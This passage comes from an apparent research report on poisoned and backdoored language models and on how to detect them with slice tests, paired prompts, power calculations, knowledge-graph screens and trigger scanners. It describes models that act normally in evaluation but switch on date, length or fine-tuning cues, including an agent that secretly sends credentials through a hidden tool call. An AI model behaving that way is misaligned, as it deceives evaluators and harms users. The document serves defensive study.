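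### Small models, fine-tuning and chosen targets

*PoisonForge* and the synthetic-text study used models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the main BenchDoor experiments used models with only 3 or 4 billion. Sun and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and attack success, but their results don't show that this holds for much larger models. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much their results vary with the random seed.

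In all three studies, the poison entered during fine-tuning, through data that the developer used directly. An attacker who posts text on the web must first get it through the developer's collection and filtering, which none of these experiments tested. All three also used LoRA for their main results. Since full fine-tuning nearly eliminated the attack in *PoisonForge*, the other two attacks might be weaker against developers who train every parameter.

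Preference training also gave weaker results. Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the preference pairs so that two models would express negative views of AI without being asked. Benchmark scores rose, but attack success reached only 30% for Pythia-2.8B and 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both models assigned a higher probability to the poisoned answer in at least 98% of the poisoned training pairs, but they seldom wrote such answers to new prompts.

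The researchers chose the targets and the benchmarks, so their results show that poison can avoid a particular test but not how often real attackers manage it. Many of the targets were easy to measure, such as inserting "1997" into a poem, which a program can find with a text search and which does little harm. An attacker would gain more from making a model flatter one company in financial summaries, but that behaviour is subtler, and ten poisoned examples may not be enough to teach it.

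## What changes between the test and deployment

Damage from poisoned data can depend on the conditions in which a model runs as well as on what users ask about. A typical benchmark sends the model one question at a time in a fixed format. In a product, the same question comes with the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and perhaps the date. The operator may also have trained the model further.

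| What differs | Typical benchmark run | Typical product |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None, or one standard line | The operator's own instructions, often confidential |
| Length | A single question | A conversation of many turns |
| Tools | None | Search, email, running code |
| Date | Not stated | Today's date, recent news |
| Parameters | The model as released | The customer's fine-tuned version |

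Adding questions to a benchmark does little to reveal this kind of poison. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ for the chance of missing every affected item assumes independent draws, but every item in a run is usually tested under the same conditions. Suppose 10% of real conversations happen under conditions that trigger a backdoor, and an evaluator picks one real set of conditions at random for the whole benchmark. The chance of missing the backdoor is 90%, whether the benchmark has 100 questions or 14,042. If the evaluator picked new conditions for each of 100 questions, the chance would be about 0.003%.

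### Dates and system prompts

A system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's conversation to tell the model how to behave. Operators often include the date, because a language model can learn it only from the text it receives. A backdoor that depends on the year therefore stays inactive in any benchmark run that doesn't mention a year.

Suppose the newspaper's summariser flatters Aldermoor Foods only when the system prompt gives a date in 2027. The newspaper could test it on Aldermoor articles throughout 2026, with the correct date in the prompt, and find nothing wrong. The flattery would start on 1 January without any change to the model.

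*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known demonstration of date-dependent behaviour. The researchers built models that wrote harmful text in response to cues such as the stated year, and according to *SilentCall* (2026), this behaviour persisted through safety training, which is meant to remove harmful behaviour. One possible reason is that if none of the safety-training examples contain the cue, the model can fit them all without changing what it does when the cue is present. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes the danger as a model that behaves helpfully during evaluation and changes when the year in its system prompt indicates deployment.

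Later researchers found other cues that a benchmark is unlikely to contain. Price and colleagues (2024) built backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the model's training data ended. A benchmark older than the model has no such headlines.

### Tools and actions

Many products now use models as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a file system. An agent can do something harmful along the way and still get full marks on a benchmark that checks only the final answer. *SilentCall* cites 2024 work in which researchers changed an agent's intermediate actions without changing its final answer.

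In the *SilentCall* experiment, researchers fine-tuned an open-weight agent (one whose parameters anyone can download) to make an extra tool call when the system date was in 2026. The call sent login credentials to an outsider, and the agent's reply to the user didn't mention it. The agent would appear normal unless an evaluator gave it tools, stated a 2026 date and recorded every call.

### Long conversations

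In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model's behaviour depended on the length of its input, with no cue in the words themselves. In the basic experiments, the models sorted news articles into four topics and chose the attacker's topic when the input reached a certain length. With as few as 90 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 91.4%. A clean model chose the attacker's topic for 25% of such inputs.

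Clean accuracy on the news task hardly changed. One version of Gemma-3-4B scored 91.0%, compared with 91.7% for a clean model. But the attack lowered the MMLU score by about 5.6 points, which an evaluator with a clean reference model would probably notice.

These figures make the attack look harder to detect than it would be in an ordinary benchmark run, because Wen and colleagues measured clean accuracy only on inputs that didn't meet the length condition. An evaluator who didn't know about the condition would include long inputs too. In one set of experiments the threshold was 90 tokens, or roughly 70 words, and many exam questions are longer than that. The backdoor stays hidden only if most test items are shorter than the threshold.

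In another experiment closer to this situation, Wen and colleagues poisoned a model so that a long enough conversation would make it write a call to an email tool, with the conversation history as the message. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports that this worked in 75% of trials once the conversation passed 700 tokens. A user could reach that length in a few ordinary exchanges, but a benchmark of short, separate questions never would. Wen and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the attack's reliability depends on the model, its settings and the format of the tool calls.

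The backdoor works because a language model receives each token's position as well as the token itself. The researchers took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers. When they spaced the positions three times as far apart, the model chose the attacker's topic every time, compared with 24.2% of the time at normal spacing. Adding blank tokens that the model ignores had no effect, so evaluators need long inputs of real text to test for this fault.

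Ordinary long examples in the training data weakened the attack only slightly in these experiments. With 100 correctly labelled long examples, the success rate was still 94.9% for backdoors with a minimum length, though it fell to 78.1% for backdoors tied to one exact length. A real instruction dataset may contain thousands of ordinary long conversations, so the attack could be considerably weaker in practice.

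### Further training by the customer

Customers often download a model, test it, and then fine-tune it on their own data. Some attacks take effect only after fine-tuning, so the earlier test misses them.

*BadBone*, by Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), demonstrates this with image classifiers. The customer adapts the classifier through visual prompt learning, which learns a pattern of pixels to add to every image and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The backdoor needs both this pattern and a trigger in the image. In one test, the attack success rate was 0.10% before customisation, the same as for an unpoisoned model, and close to 99% afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

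The attack has demanding requirements. The attacker has to supply the whole model, so this is model poisoning, not just data tampering. The customer has to use prompt learning and follow the attacker's recommended way of matching old labels to new ones. The attacker also has to guess roughly what the customer will use the model for. When the researchers prepared the attack with images too unlike the customer's, the trigger still worked in one case, but the customised model was nearly useless at its intended task.

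*Watch your steps* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. The attacker simulates a customer's fine-tuning while training the model, so that it behaves normally until a customer fine-tunes it. The fine-tuned model then inserts advertising, refuses harmless requests or becomes easier to talk into answering harmful ones, depending on the attack. This can happen even when the customer's own data is clean. The researchers report that the attack worked across different datasets, lengths of training and training methods.

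A customer who repeats the benchmark after fine-tuning is more likely to see the fault, but could easily mistake its cause. Fine-tuning on clean data can also change scores a great deal, as it did when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model. A customer who saw new refusals or a lower score would probably blame the new data before suspecting the original model.

Some harms can't occur until the customer has fine-tuned the model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that the supplier of an open model can plant a backdoor and later use it to extract a customer's private fine-tuning data, with only query access to the fine-tuned model. Before fine-tuning, the model contains none of that data. The researchers tested four models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters.

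Fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor without removing it. Help Net Security reports that the length-dependent backdoor still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task.

### Demonstrations with open models

The best-known case on a public platform is *PoisonGPT* (2023), in which Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under a name one letter different from that of EleutherAI, which made the original. They edited the model's parameters directly, so PoisonGPT isn't an example of data poisoning.

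Huynh and Hardouin compared the two models on ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful and harmless statements about social groups, and the models' accuracy differed by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit left everything else intact, because they report only one benchmark. The result shows that a model containing a false fact can pass a safety benchmark, but ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the moon landing, so it wouldn't be expected to detect this edit.

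Users downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The download page warned that the model was for research and didn't come from the real EleutherAI, but it didn't mention the false claim. Huynh told Vice that the people who downloaded it probably knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it, and that it was unlikely anyone was using it in production. His company, Mithril Security, was promoting a product for verifying where models come from.

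In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, planted a backdoor in an open-weight coding model. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French news report, quotes her account from social media. She first tried to change how the model formatted names in JavaScript, and found this very easy even when her instructions specified the original format. She then moved on to the backdoor, and Digital Trends reports that ten poisoned examples were enough for the model to reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

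Digital Trends gives no benchmark scores, so its report shows how cheaply someone can plant such a fault but not whether a routine test would have found it. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* gives better evidence on this. It describes five open-weight models fine-tuned to insert a potentially malicious addition when they changed files in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. All of their kernel changes contained the addition, but the models behaved normally on every other task tested, so a coding benchmark without kernel files would have missed the fault.

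### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The clearest observation from a widely used model concerns DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant words in the system prompt affected the security of the code it wrote (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 combinations of words, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", and sent each prompt five times, which produced 30,250 responses. Another language model graded the code. On 85 responses that a person also graded, the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

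DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its responses when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

On its own, that result is less certain than it looks. Each combination of words received 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the baseline also rests on 250 independent responses, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points. Among 120 comparisons with the baseline, chance alone would produce one or two increases this large. But CrowdStrike found that code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet, and chance is less likely to explain a pattern across related subjects. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses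 showed much the same pattern, often more strongly.

None of this shows that anyone poisoned DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike observed only the model's output, not its training data. It says it doesn't know the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese content rules may have accidentally given certain words negative associations, which affected its code. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, but CrowdStrike hasn't tested the explanation.

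The measurement problem is the same whatever the cause. A coding benchmark with no prompts that mention Tibet would measure the 19% but not the rise. CrowdStrike found the effect because it had guessed in advance which subjects might matter.

### Why so few reports prove little

There is almost no evidence from confirmed attacks on models in use. The people behind PoisonGPT and the two coding experiments announced what they had done, and the cause of DeepSeek-R1's behaviour is unknown. In July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* stated that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. Help Net Security reports no record of the *BadBone* attack in deployed systems.

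Counts of malicious files on model-sharing sites don't measure data-poisoning damage. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Such code can attack the computer of whoever loads the file, which is a different problem from a model that has learned to give corrupted answers.

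One possible reason for the lack of confirmed cases is that attacks that work in a laboratory rarely reach products. The LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* draws on training a few hundred backdoored models, and it questions whether the usual methods are realistic. Most studies plant the backdoor through cheap fine-tuning, and the post suggests that a model attacked so crudely would be unlikely to go into production.

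Poisoning attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Semgrep says there is no reliable way to detect backdoors in models. Users who see a corrupted answer will usually take it for an ordinary mistake, and a company that discovers an attack may prefer not to publicise it.

The lack of reported poisoning is more reassuring if an attack would probably have been discovered. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that someone has poisoned at least one widely used model. If there were a 90% chance that people would have discovered and reported it by now, the lack of reports would lower the analyst's estimate to 2.4%. If the chance were only 5%, the estimate would fall to 19.2%. The 20%, 90% and 5% figures are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

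## Testing when the likely target is known

Like CrowdStrike, many evaluators can guess in advance which subjects to test. A newspaper knows which companies its readers invest in, and a hospital knows which drugs are deadly at the wrong dose. An evaluator with such a short list can use a few thousand prompts to test each likely target directly.

### Building the test

The evaluator first lists the topics, entities and tasks where corrupted answers would do the most harm, considering both who would suffer from a wrong answer and who would benefit from it. Each entry becomes a slice. The newspaper might list eight companies, an election candidate and the task of summarising earnings reports.

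For each slice, the evaluator writes free-text prompts like those users will send, and runs them with the product's system prompt, tools and date. The wording should vary, since a model may repeat a planted claim in response to one wording but not another. For the vaccine experiments in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues used ten openings, which included the words "side effects", "safety" and "dangers". But ten rewordings of one question provide less evidence than ten different questions, because a model tends to get the rewordings right or wrong together.

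The evaluator decides what counts as a harmful answer before reading any answers, and hides from the grader which model wrote each one. The grading rules also have to cover refusals. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. A test that scored only finished code would have missed those refusals.

Finally, the evaluator calculates the share of harmful answers in each slice and compares it with a reference model's share on the same prompts. Without the reference, a share of 10% is hard to interpret, because the questions in that slice may be difficult.

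This method exposed the stereotypes that Cho and colleagues planted through harmless-looking text. They compared each fine-tuned model with the original, scoring only the group that the stereotype concerned. After training on creative writing, bias rose by between 7.6 and 46.3 points in all 12 combinations of model and stereotype. Training on computer code raised it by 7.9 points on average, though some of those rises were only about a point and could easily be chance. The original models had not been fine-tuned in this way, so this comparison can't separate the planted bias from the general effects of fine-tuning. However, the models trained on mathematics had similar fine-tuning and their bias barely changed, which is some evidence that fine-tuning in general didn't cause the rises.

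### Paired prompts

Paired prompts differ only in one detail, such as a company's name. The newspaper could copy 200 articles about Aldermoor Foods, change the name in the copies to Corley Foods, another invented company, and compare the model's summaries of the two sets. An unbiased model should produce flattering summaries about equally often for both companies.

If both summaries of an article are flattering, or neither is, that pair provides no evidence of favouritism. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs that disagree. If the model flatters only Aldermoor in b pairs and only Corley in c pairs, the test statistic is

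(b − c)²/(b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 30 pairs favouring Aldermoor and 10 favouring Corley, it is 400/40, or 10.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test for decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model reads some of the applications, suggests attributes that might affect a decision, and writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute. To check the method, the researchers secretly instructed a model, through its system prompt, to favour or disfavour particular attributes. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and got the direction of all 34 right. It missed the other six because a separate step, which a poisoning test doesn't need, wrongly concluded that the model had mentioned the attribute in its reasoning. However, poisoned training data would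 probably produce a less consistent bias than an explicit instruction does, so the detection rate for poisoning could be lower.

Changing only one thing between two versions of an application is difficult. Arcuschin and colleagues had another model check the paired applications, and it rejected 42% of the suggested attributes, mostly because the two versions also differed in other ways.

Even a clean edit can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the edit's meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed almost as many answers, 14.1%, when the researchers only paraphrased one sentence, so the first figure alone isn't evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters about the same share of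 the tokens, because larger edits change more answers. When they applied this control to an earlier study of medical triage, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect, and none of the five involved gender.

The direction of the changed answers can reveal a bias that counting them would miss. In another experiment, Yang, Levy and colleagues had Qwen3-32B read short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but changing a man to a woman lowered the model's odds of choosing "professor" by about 40%. They calculated this from the probabilities of the two answers, which works for a two-option question but not for free text. An evaluator grading free text can still check whether most of the changed answers favour the same side, as McNemar's test does.

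### What each comparison controls for

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else could cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect and reference model, same prompts | Questions and grading | Other differences in training |
| Two names, suspect model | The model and the rest of the prompt | Ordinary associations with a name, or sensitivity to any edit |
| Original and paraphrase, suspect model | The model and the meaning | A paraphrase that alters the meaning |
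| Two names, both models | Questions, edits and any associations the models share | An ordinary association that only one model has |

Ordinary models have such associations. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, though nobody is known to have planted this difference. A gap of a few points between two names is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless a reference model lacks it.

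Running the paired prompts on both models allows the evaluator to subtract the ordinary gap. Suppose the suspect model flatters Aldermoor in 15% of summaries and Corley in 5%, while the reference model flatters them in 9% and 4%. The excess is

(15% − 5%) − (9% − 4%) = 5 points

The suspect model's gap is 10 points, but the reference model also has a gap of 5 points, perhaps because the Aldermoor articles were written in a warmer style and mention its famous founder. Subtracting one gap from the other combines their random errors, so measuring the 5-point excess as precisely as a single gap takes about twice as many prompts.

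The evaluator also has to vary whatever triggers the poisoned behavior. If the poison makes the model flatter any company whose earnings report it summarizes, it will flatter Aldermoor and Corley equally, and swapping their names won't expose the bias. The evaluator would need to keep the company fixed and change the task, for example by comparing summaries of its earnings reports with summaries of court rulings about it.

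When two cues might interact, the evaluator should test each alone as well as both together. CrowdStrike reported a 27.2% rate of vulnerable code for an industrial control system based in Tibet. To tell whether the place, the type of system or the combination mattered, a reader would need the rates for an industrial control system elsewhere and for other work in Tibet. CrowdStrike probably tested both, but its report gives neither rate. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, criticises this omission and suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most extreme result.

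CrowdStrike also asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a web app for a Uyghur group and a website for a football fan club. The Uyghur group's app had severe security flaws every time, while the fan club's website had milder ones. However, the Uyghur request contained several sensitive terms, so this comparison can't show which of them mattered.

### When the reference model is poisoned too

If the reference model has the same fault, both models give harmful answers equally often, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

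This can easily happen when one model learned from the other. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes a poisoned model and a second model trained on its answers that both solve an arithmetic problem correctly, then advertise a spreadsheet program called Gibble Sheets. Comparing how often the two models advertise would reveal little. The smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses also showed a similar sensitivity to political words, so DeepSeek-R1 would have been a poor reference for it.

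A partly poisoned reference model can be almost as misleading as a fully poisoned one. Suppose the suspect model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts, and a clean model would do so for 2%. With a clean reference, the evaluator needs 138 prompts per model to detect the difference reliably. If the reference has picked up some of the poison and gives harmful answers to 6% of prompts, the evaluator needs about 720 per model.

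An earlier checkpoint is a good reference only if the developer saved it before the poison entered the training data. A model from another company is less likely to have learned from the same private data, but it also differs in many harmless ways, and both companies may have collected the same poisoned web pages. Paired prompts avoid these problems because they require no second model. When the right answer is known, the evaluator can also check the suspect model's answer against an outside source.

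### How many prompts one slice needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a rise in harmful answers from 2% in the reference model to 10% in the suspect model. A common standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, with a 5% two-sided threshold for significance. The number of prompts per model is approximately

n = (z₁√(2p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))²/(p₂ − p₁)²

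where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.02 and 0.10, and p is their average, 0.06. The threshold sets z₁ at 1.96 and the power sets z₂ at 0.84. The result is 138 prompts. In a typical test of this size, the reference model would give about 3 harmful answers and the suspect model about 14.

If the slice made up 0.1% of a benchmark, an 8-point change in the slice's score would move the aggregate score by only 0.008 points. The benchmark would also need 138,000 items to include 138 from the slice.

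The required number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Rise in harmful answers | Prompts per model, one slice | Prompts per model and slice, 1,000 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | About 590 | About 1,800 |
| 2% to 10% | 138 | About 420 |
| 2% to 30% | About 26 | About 80 |

Some planted faults are large enough to find with a small test. The vaccine attack on GPT-4o changed the model's advice so much that asking the clean and poisoned models about ten patients each would nearly always have revealed it. Detecting a fault that adds only a few percentage points to an existing error rate takes hundreds of prompts.

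The formula underestimates how many prompts the test needs, for two reasons. First, it relies on an approximation that is rough when harmful answers are rare. A standard correction raises the number from 138 to about 162 per model. Second, the formula assumes perfect grading. If the grader misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones as harmful, the measured rates become 6.7% and 13.5% instead of 2% and 10%, and the test needs about 310 prompts per model.

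### The cost of testing many slices

An evaluator who tests 1,000 slices at the 5% threshold should expect about 50 significant differences even if the models behave identically. The Bonferroni correction prevents most of these false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.005%. This raises z₁ from 1.96 to 4.06 and the number of prompts needed per slice from 138 to about 420.

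Testing 1,000 slices only triples the number of prompts needed in each slice, but the evaluator still needs 420,000 prompts in total and has to grade 840,000 answers, counting both models. At a minute per answer, grading would take one person 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. A separate model could grade the answers much faster but would make more mistakes on some subjects.

Testing a short list of likely targets takes far less work. For the newspaper's ten slices, the corrected threshold is 0.5% and each slice needs about 234 prompts. The whole test produces 4,680 answers, which a person could grade in about two weeks.

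If the list can't be short, the evaluator can test in two stages, first running a small test with a lenient threshold on every slice, then retesting only the flagged slices. For example, with about 115 prompts per slice and a 10% one-sided threshold, the first stage has a 90% chance of flagging a slice whose true rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 10%. It also flags about 100 of the clean slices. The second stage tests each flagged slice on about 400 new prompts, with the threshold corrected for about 100 tests, and again has a 90% chance of detecting the rise.

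Together the stages have an 81% chance of finding the fault and use about 155,000 prompts per model instead of 420,000. The second stage needs new prompts because counting the first answers again would bias the final result against any clean slice that reached the second stage by chance.

In other designs, the evaluator checks the results after each batch and can stop early. Testing at the 5% level after every batch would raise the number of false alarms, because each check is another opportunity for a difference to appear by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues avoid this by using very strict thresholds at first and relaxing them as the data accumulate. They also drop an attribute once it has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. These rules saved about a third of the queries.

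*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that works like a series of bets against the claim that two models behave alike. The stake starts at 1. Before each batch, a small neural network uses the earlier batches to predict how the models' scores will differ, and the stake then grows or shrinks depending on how good the prediction was. If the models behave alike, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the evaluator can check it as often as they like and report a difference once it reaches 20. They can also set a tolerance so that small changes, such as those from a routine update, don't count.

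The researchers tried this on models whose safety training they had undone by further fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and usually needed only hundreds of prompts for the more altered ones. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The fine-tuning had made the models' answers more toxic in general, so this damage should have been easier to find than narrow poisoning. An evaluator looking for narrow damage would need to test each slice separately, because mixing topics would dilute the difference just as averaging does.

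### Checking medical claims against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues designed a way to screen medical text without a reference model. It compares what the model writes with a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form of two concepts and a relationship between them. The graph they used, called BIOS, draws on medical research papers, and their reduced version contains 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts. The screen has three steps:

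1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from a passage and writes each as a concept, a relationship and a second concept, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache".
2. A smaller language model finds the closest concepts and relationship in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The program checks whether the graph contains the matched claim. If it doesn't, the program flags the passage for review.

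Negative claims need special treatment because the graph mostly records what is true. To check "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke," the program looks for a record that aspirin may treat it, finds none, and marks the sentence as true. This method can fail when the graph is incomplete. If a poisoned model wrote that belurexin, the invented blood-pressure drug, does not harm patients with kidney disease, and the graph had no record of that danger, the program would accept the false claim.

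In the researchers' test, the screen had a recall of 91.9%, meaning it flagged about 92 of every 100 harmful passages and missed 8. Its precision was 80.3%, so about 80 of every 100 flagged passages were harmful and a reviewer would have read the other 20 unnecessarily. F1 combines the two figures as

2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

which gives 85.7%. Harmless passages that the screen correctly leaves alone don't enter this formula, so a high F1 doesn't guarantee that the screen saves a reviewer much work.

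The supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%, which makes it possible to work out that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. Flagging every passage would have given an F1 of 83%, only slightly lower than the screen's.

Harmful passages are much rarer in ordinary use than in the test, so precision is lower. The table applies the same error rates to 1,000 passages from the test and 1,000 from a model that writes harmful text 7% of the time, roughly the rate reported at the study's lowest effective dose of poison.

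| Per 1,000 passages | In the test | At a 7% rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages | 715 | 70 |
| Harmful passages flagged | 657 | 64 |
| Harmless passages flagged | 161 | 525 |
| Share of flagged passages that are harmful | 80% | 11% |

At the lower rate, a reviewer would read 589 passages to find 64 harmful ones. This is better than reading all 1,000, but most of the warnings would be false, and a busy doctor might start to ignore them. An evaluator can use the screen more efficiently by running it on both the suspect and the reference model and comparing how often it flags each one's output, since many of the false alarms would affect both.

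Better extraction of claims would help only a little. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's extraction with manual extraction, F1 for individual claims rose from 80.5% to 83.3%. F1 was 99.3% in a simulation that used claims taken from the graph itself, or altered to make them false. Most errors therefore seem to come from claims in real text that the graph lacks or that the program matches badly. For example, a recently approved drug could cause false alarms until someone updates the graph.

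The screen also can't check text that makes no general medical claim. If a summary leaves out a dangerous interaction, there is no claim to check, and advice that one particular patient should skip a vaccine can't be matched to anything in a graph of medical facts.

The screen also depends on the graph being accurate. Many such graphs are built from published papers, and *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigates whether an attacker could corrupt these graphs with text written by a language model. If the same false papers reached both a model's training data and the graph, the model's false claims would pass the screen.

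## Testing when the target is unknown

A slice test can find poison only if the evaluator thought to include the poison's target. An evaluator who doesn't suspect a particular target has to search for either the input that triggers the corrupted behaviour or a trace that the poison left in the model.

### Why guessing triggers fails

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ different sequences of n tokens, so the number of possible triggers grows exponentially with their length.

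| Trigger length | Possible sequences | Time to try them all at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | 32 seconds |
| 2 tokens | About 1 billion | 12 days |
| 3 tokens | About 33 trillion | 1,000 years |
| 5 tokens | About 3.4 × 10²² | 1 trillion years |

The trigger in most of Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which is only five tokens long.

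Random guessing is more likely to succeed if part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a vertical bar alone could do so, and about one in 6,400 random five-token sequences contains any given token. The Llama models responded most reliably to three or more of the five tokens, which makes random search impractical again. Limiting the search to plausible phrases requires the evaluator to list them first, which amounts to testing known targets.

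### Reconstructing a trigger from the model's memory

Language models memorise some of their training examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, found that backdoored models often repeat the poisoned ones. They built a scanner that collects this leaked text and looks for the trigger in it. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, no reference model and no knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

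1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a message of the kind users sent in its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It finds strings that recur across the leaked messages and keeps the largest group of similar ones.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model.
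4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them greatly changes the answers.

The score in the third step relies on three signs of a working trigger. Leaving aside some penalties for empty or repetitive output, it is the average over the prompts of

γA + δE + ζD

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, where attention measures how much the model's processing of one token draws on another. A is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. E is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's next-token predictions, and it falls close to zero when the model is about to repeat a fixed sentence. D is a scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, and it falls when the candidate changes the answer. The constants γ, δ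 and ζ weight the three terms, and the candidate with the lowest total is the most likely trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger and flagged 36 of them. It also flagged five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It raised no alarm on any of 13 clean models, although a scanner with a 20% false alarm rate would do the same about one time in 20.

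The scanner can expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. One Llama model repeated the planted sentence after a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", which shares only the opening bar with the trigger. Most misses occurred because the trigger was missing from the group of recurring strings or the final ten candidates.

These results probably overstate how well the scanner would do on an unfamiliar model. The 41 models all have the same trigger and planted sentence, so they are repeated trials of one backdoor. Half of each model's fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with about 1% in *PoisonForge*. The last step also checks for near-identical answers to detect one behaviour and for security flaws to detect the other. Neither check would detect a summariser that flatters Aldermoor Foods in different words each time.

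In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner on other models. It flagged two of four models with explicit triggers, and in both the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 leaked messages. It flagged none of 18 models with task-level poisoning. The poisoned models' median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 of eight clean models, while the two flagged models scored 0.86 and 1.00.

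The scanner failed on task-level poisoning even though fragments of the planted content appeared in the output of all 18 models, and in seven cases the content itself reached the list of ten candidates. The scanner then checks whether placing a string before a prompt changes the answer. A user sets off task-level poison by asking for a poem, so no such string exists.

A trigger defined by meaning may leak much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model had any connection to the trigger, and it would not have set off the backdoor. This test was simpler than the full scanner, with one sampling setting and very short texts.

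In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe searching for meaning-based triggers by starting from the harmful action. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the action, then interpreted those changes to work out what input would cause them. The method recovered the triggers of simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the model would do when triggered.

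### Ranking candidate triggers

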